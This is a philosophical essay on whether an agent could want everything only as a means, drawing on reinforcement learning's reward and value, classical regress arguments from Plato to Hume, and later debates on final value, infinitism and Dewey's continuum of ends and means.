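# Can an Agent's Goals Be Purely Instrumental?

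## What it means to want something only as a means

A person who wants chocolate may also want to drive to the shop that sells it, and so want the car keys. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, uses this example to introduce the distinction between means and ends, which is much older than AI. The person wants the keys and the drive for the sake of the chocolate, and wants the chocolate because it is pleasant to eat. Most people would stop giving reasons there. Aristotle argued that every chain of reasons like this has to stop at something people want for itself, but it is not obvious that he was right. An agent might want everything for the sake of something further, and the question is whether such an agent could be coherent, or could choose anything at all.

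An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. A goal is instrumental if the agent wants it because of what it leads to, and terminal if the agent wants it for its own sake. Philosophers more often call a terminal goal a "final end". A purely instrumental agent would value every state of the world only for what follows from it, and so would have no terminal goals.

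In Yudkowsky's story, the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop. The driver takes the keys back out of the pocket but still wants chocolate, and orders a chocolate pizza. Instrumental goals typically lapse once the agent believes they no longer lead to anything it wants. A goal can also be both instrumental and wanted for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because worry would keep him awake. He would still want it if his insomnia were cured. So an agent whose goals are all useful is purely instrumental only if it wants each of them solely as a means.

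The word "terminal" needs care because nearly everything has consequences. Yudkowsky describes someone who would give their sister penicillin to save her life, but would hold back on learning that her survival would somehow destroy the Earth. He thinks it absurd to conclude that her life was only ever a means. A small mathematical model of a decision-maker is more precise than English here. It has a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a probability for each outcome given each action, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Suppose the utility is 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3.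 Terminal goals are whatever the utility function assigns value to, and an outcome includes everything that happens, including any destruction of the Earth.

Instrumental goals don't appear in this model because actions lead straight to outcomes, but they do appear once we add the causal steps in between. If state B tends to lead to C however the agent reached B, the agent can save effort by first working out how to reach B. For Yudkowsky, an instrumental value is only this kind of planning shortcut, and a sensible agent drops it wherever B would not lead to C. For example, someone who wants a car door open in order to get into the car would not rip the door off with a steam shovel. Instrumental values also depend entirely on belief. An agent that came to think penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting penicillin, even though its utility function hadn't changed.

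This account rules out a purely instrumental agent by construction. If every outcome had the same utility, every action would have the same expected utility, and the model would give no reason to pick one over another. This is the usual way of modelling choice, but not the only one, so the argument leaves open whether an agent could work differently.

### Worth and wanting

Much of the philosophical literature is about what is worth wanting rather than what people want. Final value is the worth a thing has for its own sake, whether or not anyone wants it. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives cases where what people value differs from what has value. A miser values money for its own sake, though money is only worth having for what it does. A child loves a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, though the bear has no value. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia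 before anybody knew enough to want it. The miser and the child show that an agent could have terminal goals even if nothing had final value.

Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983) separates two contrasts that earlier writers had often treated as one. Final goods contrast with instrumental goods, as ends do with means. Intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, contrast with extrinsic goods, which get it from some other source. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999) defines a thing as intrinsically valuable insofar as its value depends on its internal properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) discusses Shelly Kagan's example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. One might well think this pen worth keeping for its own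 sake, though an identical pen from the same workshop would not be. If so, the pen has final value, but that value is extrinsic because it comes from the pen's history, which is not an internal property. This would count against the traditional view, on which valuing a thing for its own sake is just valuing it for what it is like in itself.

Korsgaard suggests that people value a beautifully enamelled frying pan for its own sake, but only on condition that it is useful. Similarly, Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, describes a cyclist who wants a bicycle in order to win races and also appreciates it for the sleek design that makes it fast. The cyclist might well lose interest in the bicycle on finding that it was slow. These cases make the earthquake test less decisive than it looked, because a goal that lapses when it stops being useful may still have been, in part,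 a terminal goal conditional on usefulness. A goal is merely instrumental when the agent's interest in it derives from an interest in something else, and behaviour is only a rough guide to whether it does.

People can also value a thing for the sake of something else for reasons unrelated to its effects. Langton's Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. Tenen adds the cook who values sugar as a part of the cake, and the miner who values a canary as a sign that the air is safe. These people need not value the thing for itself, but they don't value it simply as a cause of something better either. "Not terminal" is therefore a wider category than "instrumental". The purely instrumental agent's values are instrumental in this narrower sense, because it cares about each state only for what comes after.

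### Chains, circles and endless series

It helps to draw an agent's goals as a graph, with a dot for each goal and an arrow from each means to whatever it serves. The keys have an arrow to the car, the car to the shop, the shop to the chocolate. Several arrows can leave one dot, since money serves many purposes, and several can arrive. A goal with no arrow leaving it serves nothing further, so if the agent wants it at all, the agent wants it for itself. (The converse fails. The father's concern for his child has an arrow to a good night's sleep and is a terminal goal all the same.)

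A path that follows the arrows from any dot may stop, as it does at the chocolate. It may return to an earlier goal, as when someone eats to have the strength to work and works to pay for food. Or it may continue through new goals forever, as when an investor wants each sum of money only to make a larger one. Philosophers call this last kind of series a regress, in which each item depends on the next and none is the last.

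A purely instrumental agent's goals can form only circles and endless chains, because a path that ended would end at a terminal goal. If the agent has finitely many goals, at least one circle must exist. Suppose it has ten goals, each with an arrow leading to another. Following the arrows for ten steps makes eleven visits to only ten goals, so the path must visit some goal twice. An agent with limited memory could avoid circles only by storing a rule that generates new goals without limit, such as "whatever sum you have, want double".

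Whether an agent's goals form a circle or an endless line can depend on how finely one describes them. Eating and working form a circle when described as kinds of activity, since the agent eats to work and works to eat. But causes come before their effects, so the individual events form an endless line. Monday's breakfast gives strength for Monday's work, which pays for Tuesday's breakfast, and so on. An objection to circular goals may not apply to the same life described day by day, so anyone who raises one has to say which description it applies to.

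### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, has exact terms for most of this. At each step the agent is in some *state* and takes an *action*, which leads to the next state, possibly with some chance involved. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The *reward* is the number that a state or step earns by itself. The *value function* gives the total future reward expected from each state. Later reward usually counts for less, because it is multiplied by the *discount factor*, γ, a number that is at most 1, for each step of delay.

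We can model the trip to the shop as three states, with a reward of 1 for eating the chocolate on the last step, no other reward, and γ = 0.9. Eating the chocolate leads to an end state, where nothing more happens and the value is 0.

| State | Reward on the next step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in hand | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| At the shop | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Chocolate in hand | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |

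Each line of the table applies the Bellman equation: a state's value equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In symbols, V(s) = r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. If chance or the policy allows several next states, one takes the average. Values depend on the policy as well as the state, so the keys would be worth nothing to an agent whose policy was to stay at home.

*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) offers an interpretation of discounting other than impatience, in which the agent has a fixed probability of 1 − γ at each step of permanently entering a state without reward. If γ = 0.9, that probability is 0.1, and the agent has a 0.81 probability of avoiding that state for two steps. Discounting also keeps infinite sums finite. With the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

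In this model, reward represents the terminal goal, and value includes the instrumental part. The keys have no reward of their own, so their whole value of 0.81 comes from what happens later. A state like the father's concern would have both its own reward and value from its consequences, which the Bellman equation adds together. The two can also have opposite signs. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, describe an agent that moves at random over a grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One square gives the agent 10 points when it leaves but sends it to a spot near the edge, so the square's value is only 8.8. Another gives 5 points but sends the agent somewhere better, so its value is 5.3.

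The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, calls rewards primary and values secondary, and adds, "Without rewards there could be no values". This is hard to dispute, because value is defined as expected reward. A purely instrumental agent would get zero reward in every state, so each state's value would be just the discounted value of the next state, V(s) = γV(s′). If the states form a circle and the discount factor γ is below 1, the only solution is for every state to have zero value.

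The difference between reward and value can affect behaviour, because two agents can both want a state and act quite differently if one of them wants it only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example. Its world has a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal state with a large reward M. The agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and afterwards it falls back into the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time. The best policy is to keep making the trip. But if a designer who knows that the intermediate state is useful gives it a reward of just M/20, an agent that maximises this altered reward goes to the intermediate state and stays there. By the original measure it earns −1 a step, the worst possible average. The paper proves that mixing any fixed degree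 of value into reward has the same result, provided M is large enough and the wait is long enough, though the theorem covers only this small world.

The same paper explains why the mistake is easy to make. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, an assistant watching her cannot tell from the choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them but wants to be healthy. Choices reflect an option's overall value, which combines its value in itself with its value as a means to something else.

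In the model, a single number both drives learning and defines what the agent is after, but a real agent's reward may not tell us its terminal goals. In talk slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx argues that these roles are separate in natural agents, whose reward signals are evidence about what the mind is trying to obtain rather than the thing itself. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the states that a trained agent's policy leads it to pursue from the reward function that scores its success. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, doubts that reward and value together capture everything a person cares about. Her example is Masha, who has given up a religious upbringing and sincerely disavows its dietary law, but still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?" Aronowitz thinks some of what Masha values survives in how she divides up her options.

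### Worth, motive and training

These distinctions split the question into three. Can anything be worth having only as a means if nothing has final value? Can all of an agent's motives be instrumental, regardless of what is worth having? What do the goals a system acquires through training depend on, and would they last if the reward stopped? Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

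Philosophical argument is almost the only way to study what is worth wanting, because records of what people want can't establish what deserves to be wanted. Formal proofs can show which patterns of value and preference are consistent under stated assumptions, and so which motives are possible in principle, but not that any creature has them. Experiments can show what animals, people and trained models keep pursuing after the original reward is gone, but it is often hard to tell whether they now want the thing for its own sake or still expect to get something from it.

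## Whether a chain of means must end in something wanted for itself

Philosophers have usually thought a purely instrumental agent impossible because a chain of means has to end in something wanted for itself. Socrates makes this argument in Plato's *Lysis*, a dialogue about friendship (quoted here from W. R. M. Lamb's translation, hosted by Perseus). He says that a sick man is a friend to medicine for the sake of health. If health is a friend too, it must be one for the sake of something else, and so on. (The Greek word for "friend" also means "dear", so the argument covers anything a person values.) Socrates says the speakers will wear themselves out unless they reach "the one original friend", for whose sake all the rest are dear. He imagines a father who believes that wine would save his son, who has drunk hemlock. The father would value the wine, and even the cup it came in, for his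 son's sake, but nobody would say that he valued them as he valued his son.

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we choose everything for the sake of something else, the series will go on without limit and desire will be "empty and futile", in the translation used in *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas 2005). Thomas Aquinas tries to explain why in *Man's Ultimate End*, the opening question of the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He compares ends to a series of moving things, each of which moves the next only because something else is moving it. Without a first mover, nothing in the series would move. He gives the ultimate end the same role in desire, so an agent without one would want nothing.

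Hume gives a later version in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). In his example, a man exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. Or he may answer that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure. Hume thinks it absurd to ask why he wants pleasure, because it can't be that "one thing can always be a reason, why another is desired".

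These versions have a common core:

1. The agent wants some things.
2. If it wants a thing only as a means, it wants that thing because of something else it wants.
3. So if it wanted everything only as a means, its reasons would either go on forever or come back to where they started.
4. Reasons that go on forever or come back to where they started can't account for the agent's wanting anything.
5. So the agent wants at least one thing for its own sake.

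Step 2 follows from the meaning of "only as a means", and step 3 follows because a path through the agent's goals can only stop, return to an earlier goal or continue without end. The argument therefore depends on step 4, and most writers who use that step give little support for it.

Aristotle mentions only a series without limit, but Vranas points out that a finite series can also lack a last member, if a is for the sake of b, b for the sake of c, and c for the sake of a. Several commentators seem to have missed this, and Vranas thinks Aquinas was one of them. Some defenders of Aristotle reply that such a circle counts as infinite because one can go round it forever. Vranas answers that a thing wanted for its own sake would then also count as infinite, because it is a circle with one member, and Aristotle certainly thought that people want some things for their own sake.

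### What the argument is supposed to prove

Hume concludes that something has to motivate people by attracting them directly, through its "agreement with human sentiment and affection". He doesn't claim that it has any worth apart from their reaction to it. A purely instrumental agent would be a counterexample to his conclusion.

Other writers use the same steps to reach a conclusion about worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value gives the example of someone who keeps asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good because it gives them pleasure, but at some point the only answer left is that something just is good. The entry concludes that derived goodness has to come from something whose goodness is not derived. This could be true even if some agent wanted nothing for its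 own sake, since that agent might fail to want what is worth wanting.

The source of worth may also lie in the chooser rather than in a further goal at the end of the chain. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect*, examines Korsgaard's argument that whatever people choose gets its goodness from their power of rational choice, which must then have unconditional value. Korsgaard presents this as Kant's argument, but Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, holds that the passage she relies on only surveys candidates for an objective end and contains no regress.

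Plato, Aristotle and Aquinas also conclude that there is one supreme end. This claim is much stronger than is needed to answer whether an agent's goals can be purely instrumental. An agent that wanted chocolate and its sister's survival, each for its own sake and neither for the sake of the other, would have two terminal goals but no supreme end.

### From every chain to a single end

Even if every chain of means ends somewhere, it does not follow that they all lead to one supreme end. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, use mammals to illustrate the general error: every mammal has a mother, but no animal is the mother of all mammals. The premise has the form ∀y∃x ("for each y there is an x"), while the conclusion has the form ∃x∀y ("there is an x for every y"). *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* mentions a comparison with roads, which may all end somewhere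 without all ending in the same place.

Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach are among the philosophers who accused Aristotle of this fallacy. According to Green's *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, some accusers find it in the first lines of the *Ethics* and others in the sentence about empty desire.

Vranas defends that sentence by taking it literally, following a neglected suggestion by Michael Wedin. On this reading, Aristotle starts with two separate conditions rather than deriving the supreme end from the claim that desire must stop. One is that some end is universal, meaning that we want everything because of it. The other is that some end is non-instrumental, which in Vranas's usage means that we don't want it because of anything else. Vranas proves that if both conditions hold, exactly one end is universal, and that same end is the only non-instrumental one. Suppose that a is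 universal. Then we want every other end because of a, so only a can be non-instrumental. If another end b were universal too, we would want a because of b, and no end would be non-instrumental, which contradicts the second condition.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that a universal end exists. Aristotle supports this assumption by arguing that some pursuits direct others. Horsemanship directs bridle making, generalship directs horsemanship, and political science directs them all. The translator C. D. C. Reeve suggests that this would repair the inference, because all the chains would then lead to the end of political science, the master science. It is not obvious that anyone's goals are organised this way, let alone that every agent's must be.

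Aquinas has separate arguments for a single end, so he doesn't commit the fallacy. In one of them he takes an ultimate end to be a complete good that leaves nothing further to desire, and there can't be two of those. But a terminal goal need not be complete, because someone who wants chocolate for its own sake usually wants other things as well. Aquinas considers the objection that some writers had listed four ultimate ends (pleasure, tranquillity, natural blessings and virtue), and replies that they meant one good with four parts. Any list of terminal goals could be counted as a single end in this way, and the claim that there is only one would then exclude very little.

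### Where the wanting comes from

If the argument only has to show that the agent has some terminal goal, the remaining difficulty is step 4. An endless series is not a problem in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers, each of which has a successor. A series in which every event has an earlier cause is harder to accept, but only because we have good evidence that the past is finite. A chain of means runs into the future, so that evidence doesn't count against it.

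An endless chain of means wouldn't stop an agent from acting. Aquinas says that deliberation would never finish if there were no first step to take. But an investor who wants each sum of money only to make a larger one does have a first step, which is to invest what is in the account today. Aquinas is right that such an investor's intentions would never come to rest, but this doesn't show that such a life is impossible.

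Aquinas's comparison with moving things supports his argument less than it seems to. Removing the first mover stops a series that has one, but an endless series has no first mover to remove. He accepts endless series whose members are joined only "incidentally", such as the ever larger numbers that reason can think of. He objects only to those in which each member acts through another, as he thinks ends do.

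The encyclopedia illustrates the worry with an analogy. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the borrowing stops with somebody, that person has one bag fewer and we know where Anne's sugar came from. If it never stops, Anne has gained a bag without anyone losing one, and we haven't explained where it came from.

The philosopher Bob Hale's distinction between transmissive and non-transmissive explanations shows what is odd about an endless chain of means. In a transmissive explanation, one item gets a property from the next, which must already have the property to pass it on. For example, Breanna can't lend sugar she doesn't have. In a non-transmissive explanation, the next item may also have the property, but that doesn't help explain why the earlier one has it. An endless series of transmissive explanations arguably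 fails to explain why anything has the property at all.

A means does seem to get its appeal from the end it serves. Hume observes that if we were indifferent to an end, we would be equally indifferent to the means to it, and the father would have no use for the wine if he didn't care about his son. The wine's power to cure, however, depends on chemistry, and the wine would have it whether or not anyone wanted the boy to live. So an endless chain in which each thing leads to the next raises no difficulty unless the agent is also supposed to want each thing because it wants the next.

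The philosopher Graham Priest, whom the encyclopedia discusses, gives reason to doubt that the agent would therefore want nothing. He describes an endless row of objects, each either active or passive. An object becomes active only if the one before it is active and makes it so. Two arrangements fit this rule, one in which every object is active and one in which every object is passive. In the first, each object is active because of the one before it, but nothing in the row explains why they are all active rather than all passive. That explanation would have to come from outside the row.

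The investor, likewise, could consistently want every sum for the sake of the next or be indifferent to all of them. The chain of reasons doesn't determine which, but upbringing or natural selection could. Step 4 is therefore too strong as a claim about motives, because whatever causes a whole series of desires need not itself be desired. It is more plausible as a claim about worth. An upbringing that makes someone want money doesn't make the money worth having, and it is hard to say what else outside the chain would.

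A defender of the argument can add that if upbringing left the investor wanting the next sum whatever came after it, then the investor wants that sum for its own sake. A purely instrumental investor would have to lose interest in every sum if they stopped caring about larger ones. Priest's example allows for such an investor, but the condition is demanding, and wanting more money after every gain doesn't show that anyone meets it.

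Even if an endless series of means is possible, there may be reason to doubt that one exists. The metaphysician Ross Cameron, writing about things that depend on other things for their existence, argues that one explanation for a whole group of facts is better than endlessly many separate ones. The same reasoning would favour Hume's account of the man who exercises, because a single dislike of pain explains many of his habits. This reasoning suggests what people are probably like, but it does not show that any other kind of agent is incoherent.

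Some recent readers think Aristotle never meant to prove that a purely instrumental agent is impossible. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* (2026) interprets "empty and futile" as a criticism of people who reason badly about how to live, so that the argument recommends organising one's life around a final end. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, grants that the claim about futile desire appears false as it stands, but finds it plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. On either reading, a purely instrumental agent might exist and be worse off for it.

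### Instrumental value without final value

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley attacked the argument about worth in a 1965 paper. Like John Dewey before him, he held that nothing is an end in every context, and he concluded that all value is extrinsic. (Beardsley and his critics call final value "intrinsic value".) Conee (1980) reconstructs the dispute in an appendix to *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness*. In Beardsley's statement of the argument, an instrumentally valuable thing gets its value from what it leads to, so nothing in the series has value unless something in it has value of its own. He objects that this is not a purely formal proof, since a person can affirm instrumental value and deny final value without contradiction. Conee finds the objection obscure. A claim such as "red is a color" can be obvious without following from definitions.

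Beardsley also considers the argument that we couldn't know that anything is useful unless we knew that something was good in itself. His counterexample is health. We can see that healthy people get on with what they are doing, and that illness creates problems and makes them harder to solve, without an opinion about what is ultimately good. Conee replies that this shows only that health helps people get what they seek. To know that health leads to something *good*, we would have to know that getting on with one's pursuits is good or leads to something good.

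Beardsley also argues, more broadly, that the concept of final value has no application, because even if something had final value, we could not know it, and so its value could play no part in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this conclusion goes too far, since not knowing whether anything has final value would not show that nothing does. Even if nothing did, it might still be possible for something to have it.

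Conee argues that people who disagree about whether instrumental value requires final value are often using different concepts of instrumental value. On one concept, "instrumentally valuable" means "leading to something of final value", so the requirement is true by definition and settles nothing. On another, it means "generally useful for getting something people seek", which doesn't require final value because people can seek things that have no worth. The second concept is the relevant one for motives, and it doesn't support the claim that every agent must have a terminal goal.

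The interesting cases lie between these. In one, a thing is instrumentally valuable if it leads to something that is good on balance, once we count all its effects. Conee argues that things could have this kind of value too in a world where nothing is good for its own sake. A boy who plugs a leaking dike does something valuable if he prevents a catastrophe, even if no positive good comes of it. The same is true of an inoculation against a dreadful disease, or a treatment that relieves pain. So the argument from borrowing fails for this concept, because a thing can gain value by preventing harm without borrowing it from anything good.

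But the refutation doesn't support the case for a purely instrumental agent. The boy's act has value because the flood would cause suffering, which is bad apart from its further effects. An agent whose only aim was to avoid pain would have a terminal goal. Later in the *Lysis*, Socrates raises a similar possibility, that we love the good only as a cure for evil. He argues against it by saying that desires that are neither good nor bad would remain even if all evil were gone, and people would still hold dear the things they desired.

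Conee then narrows the concept again, to cover only things that help cause something "positively worthwhile". An event is positively worthwhile if it is still good overall after we subtract the value it and its effects have from preventing harm. He argues that the requirement does hold for this narrower concept.

In any possible world where nothing is good for its own sake, we can treat all the positively worthwhile events that something helped to cause as one large event. Nothing in that world can have more instrumental value of this kind than the large event has positive worth, because the large event includes every worthwhile effect. By assumption, its parts have no final value. They may have value as causes, but the large event also includes whatever worthwhile things they cause, and we mustn't count the same value twice. For example, if an event's only value is that it causes something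 worth 10, the two together are worth 10, not 20. Once we leave out the value that each part has as a cause, nothing is left, so the large event is worth zero at best. Therefore, nothing in that world has instrumental value of this kind.

The rule against double counting is clearly right when a series has a last member, but it is less clear that Conee can apply it to an endless one. In an endless series, we would ignore each event's value because the next event's value already represents it, and then ignore the next event's value for the same reason. An opponent might say that this postpones counting the value at every step but never shows that the value is zero. Paul Taylor and Gilbert Harman both held that an endless series of this sort is consistent, and they would presumably resist Conee's use of the rule here. Harman's example is a series in which each member is desirable only because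 the next one is.

Taylor says people in such a world would be practical and good at getting things done, but would have "no reason for getting one thing done rather than another". This seems slightly overstated, since they could reject a step that failed to lead to the next thing they wanted. But they would have no reason to follow one endless chain rather than another, so the consistency of their values would not be enough to guide all their choices.

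Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, thinks the regress shows only that the idea of final value is a necessary part of how we think about moral value, not that anything has final value. This would be compatible with Beardsley's claim that nothing has final value. It would also tell us about people who think in moral terms, but perhaps little about an animal or a computer program.

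### Endless chains of reasons

Beliefs face the same problem as desires. If a neighbour tells you that a snake has escaped from the zoo, you have a reason to think it is under your bed, but only if you have a reason to trust the neighbour. The neighbour may have heard it from the police, who may have heard it from the director of the zoo. Atkinson and Peijnenburg use this example to introduce a trilemma that writers attribute to the ancient sceptic Agrippa: the reasons must stop arbitrarily, go in a circle, or continue forever. Foundationalists hold that the reasons stop at beliefs that need no support from others, so the stopping point is not arbitrary. Infinitists accept that the reasons continue forever.

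Peter Klein is the best-known infinitist. He holds that a justified belief requires an endless series of available reasons, each supporting the one before. He answers the sugar problem by arguing that the support is non-transmissive. One claim might be a reason for another simply because it raises the other's probability, whether or not the first claim is itself justified. The first claim must still be justified, but its justification isn't what makes it a reason.

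This defence doesn't transfer easily to desire. Just as one claim can raise the probability of another, an action can raise the probability of an outcome, but that was never in question. An agent can know that the keys lead to the car, the car to the shop and so on without end, and still have no interest in any of them. A reason for belief may count as a reason before we know whether it is justified, but an agent doesn't want something as a means until they want what it leads to.

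Probability theory gives a more exact defense of endless chains. In *Probabilistic Justification and the Regress Problem*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2008) answer two foundationalist objections to infinite chains of probabilistic justification. Their central result is that an endless chain of conditional probabilities can give its first claim a definite probability, even though no claim in the chain starts with a probability of its own.

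To see how, suppose that each claim has probability 0.9 if the next one is true and 0.2 if the next one is false. Write P₀ for the probability of the first claim, P₁ for the second, and so on. The first claim can be true in either case, so we weight the two figures by how likely each case is:

P₀ = 0.9 × P₁ + 0.2 × (1 − P₁) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P₁

The same equation holds for P₁ and P₂. Substituting it repeatedly gives

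P₀ = 0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.7ⁿ × Pₙ

As n grows, the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − 0.7) and the last term approaches zero. So P₀ is 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. The table shows how little Pₙ, the far end of the chain, affects P₀. Each row gives the range of values P₀ could take if we knew only that Pₙ lies between 0 and 1.

| Number of links, n | Range of P₀ with 0.9 and 0.2 | Range of P₀ with 0.9 and 0 |
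|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 to 0.900 | 0 to 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.438 to 0.781 | 0 to 0.729 |
| 10 | 0.648 to 0.676 | 0 to 0.349 |
| 20 | 0.666 to 0.667 | 0 to 0.122 |

In a chain of twenty links, whether the last claim is certainly true or certainly false makes almost no difference to the probability of the first, so a foundation would add almost nothing. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations".

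In the right-hand column, a claim can't be true unless the next one is, so the equation becomes P₀ = 0.9 × P₁. Each further link reduces P₀ by a tenth, and in the limit P₀ is zero. If we also replace 0.9 with 1, so that each claim is true exactly when the next one is, we get P₀ = P₁ = P₂ and so on. Any number between 0 and 1 satisfies that, as in Priest's row of objects. The definite answer of 2/3 therefore depends on the 0.2, the probability that a claim is true when the next one is false.

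*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* accepts that infinitely many conditional probabilities could justify a probability for the first claim, but argues, against Atkinson and Peijnenburg, that such a justification is consistent with foundationalism. One could describe the 0.9 and the 0.2 as the foundation, since the calculation takes them as given. The infinitist can reply that they are facts about how claims are connected, and that no claim in the chain is basic.

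For desires, the 0.2 is more of a problem, because it amounts to wanting every state a little for its own sake. The equation P₀ = 0.2 + 0.7 × P₁ has the same form as the Bellman equation, V(s) = r + γV(s′), with a reward of 0.2 at every step and a discount factor of 0.7. An agent with those values would have no *last* goal, and the far future would hardly affect what it wanted now. This is a coherent alternative to a chain that ends in one supreme goal, but a purely instrumental agent would need r = 0 at every step. With probabilities, setting the 0.2 to zero makes P₀ zero too. That proof doesn't apply to desires, because it relies on probabilities not exceeding 1, and the definition of a purely instrumental agent doesn't limit how much it can want a distant state.

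## Whether means and ends can support one another

An agent with finitely many goals and no terminal goal must pursue some of them in a circle, each for the sake of the next, so it matters whether goals in a circle can support one another. Someone who eats in order to work and works in order to eat has a reason for each activity, but seems to lack a reason for doing both rather than neither. Some philosophers think that this worry comes from picturing reasons as a chain, and that our goals are more like a network in which support can run in many directions.

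The claim that means and ends support one another could mean that people want nothing for its own sake. It could also mean that they have terminal goals, but that their other goals can give them reasons to adopt, keep or drop those terminal goals. Only the first reading would make people purely instrumental agents. Few of the philosophers who reject the picture of goals as a chain from means to ends accept that reading, though John Dewey, the American pragmatist, comes closest to doing so.

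### Dewey's continuum of ends and means

In his *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey argued that means and ends form a continuum. Whatever we aim at takes effort or sacrifice to reach and has effects of its own, and we can't sensibly judge how good it is without considering these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. Thinking about how to get to the lake makes it seem less attractive, and she reconsiders whether she wants to go.

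Dewey calls the goal a person has in mind an "end-in-view", and he says it is also a means. Dewey (1964) points out that a man's idea of a house to be built differs from the finished house, and that the idea is "itself a means for directing action". This seems right, but it doesn't make the house a means. The man may use the idea to build the house and still want the house for its own sake.

Dewey accepts that the walker has to care about something while she deliberates. She wouldn't give up the lake if she didn't mind getting hurt. He says judgment eventually meets "the brute act of holding something dear as its limit". But she can question what she holds dear on another occasion, perhaps because of what happened when she acted on it. She takes some concern for granted whenever she deliberates, but it need not always be the same one. This is a good reply to the view that deliberation needs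 an end beyond all question. It doesn't get rid of terminal goals, because on each occasion she may still want something for its own sake.

Critics of Dewey object that revising an end doesn't show that a person never wanted it for itself. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman discovers that ice cream gives her stomach aches and switches to a lactose-free kind. She presumably liked ice cream for its taste, and she dislikes stomach aches for how they feel. The discovery changed what she eats, but it didn't turn the taste into a means to something else. An agent with two terminal goals would behave the same way when those goals conflicted.

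The critics also accuse Dewey of confusing a goal with the plan for reaching it. The log is part of the walker's plan but not part of being at the lake, and she would happily do without it. She wants the log for the sake of the lake, not the reverse. So judging means and ends together, as we should, doesn't make the relation between them symmetrical.

Dewey also claims that reasoning about means can change what we want for its own sake. For example, a man shopping for a suit usually cares more about durability and price than about style. But he needs this suit for job interviews, which gives him a reason to weigh style more heavily, and after deliberating he comes to prize style more than he did before. According to the encyclopedia, whether a quality is "intrinsic" or "instrumental" depends on how the person regards it at the time. If so, a terminal goal can start out as a means, but it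 is still a terminal goal once the man has it.

Dewey himself may not have disagreed. Some readers deny that he had any notion of intrinsic value, but McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, argues that he refined the notion rather than abandoning it. Dewey describes enjoyments as values "in and of themselves". He denies that health is an "absolute end in itself", but his reason is that health is one natural good among many, with a place in a larger whole. On this reading, he rejects only the idea of an end that is fixed for all circumstances. Garver, in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, adds that Dewey thought belief in ultimate ends contributed to fanaticism. This is a reason to keep questioning our goals, but not to think that people lack terminal ones.

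Dewey's account of infants is a better challenge to the regress argument, because it suggests that an agent can start moving without an end. A newborn cries when it is hungry without aiming at anything. It then notices that crying brings food and relief, and begins to cry *in order to* get them. Activity comes before goals, so Aquinas was wrong to think that nothing would move without an ultimate end. But an agent that acted only on impulse would have no instrumental goals either. Once the baby cries on purpose, it wants relief from hunger, presumably as an end in itself.

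### Circles and networks

The most developed alternative to the chain is Henry Richardson's book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), which applies coherentism, better known as a theory of belief, to goals. The simplest version of that theory would allow belief A to justify belief B while B justifies A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the view of Laurence BonJour, who thinks that justification belongs primarily to whole systems of belief. On his view, a system is justified because its beliefs fit together, and a single belief is justified only by belonging to such a system.

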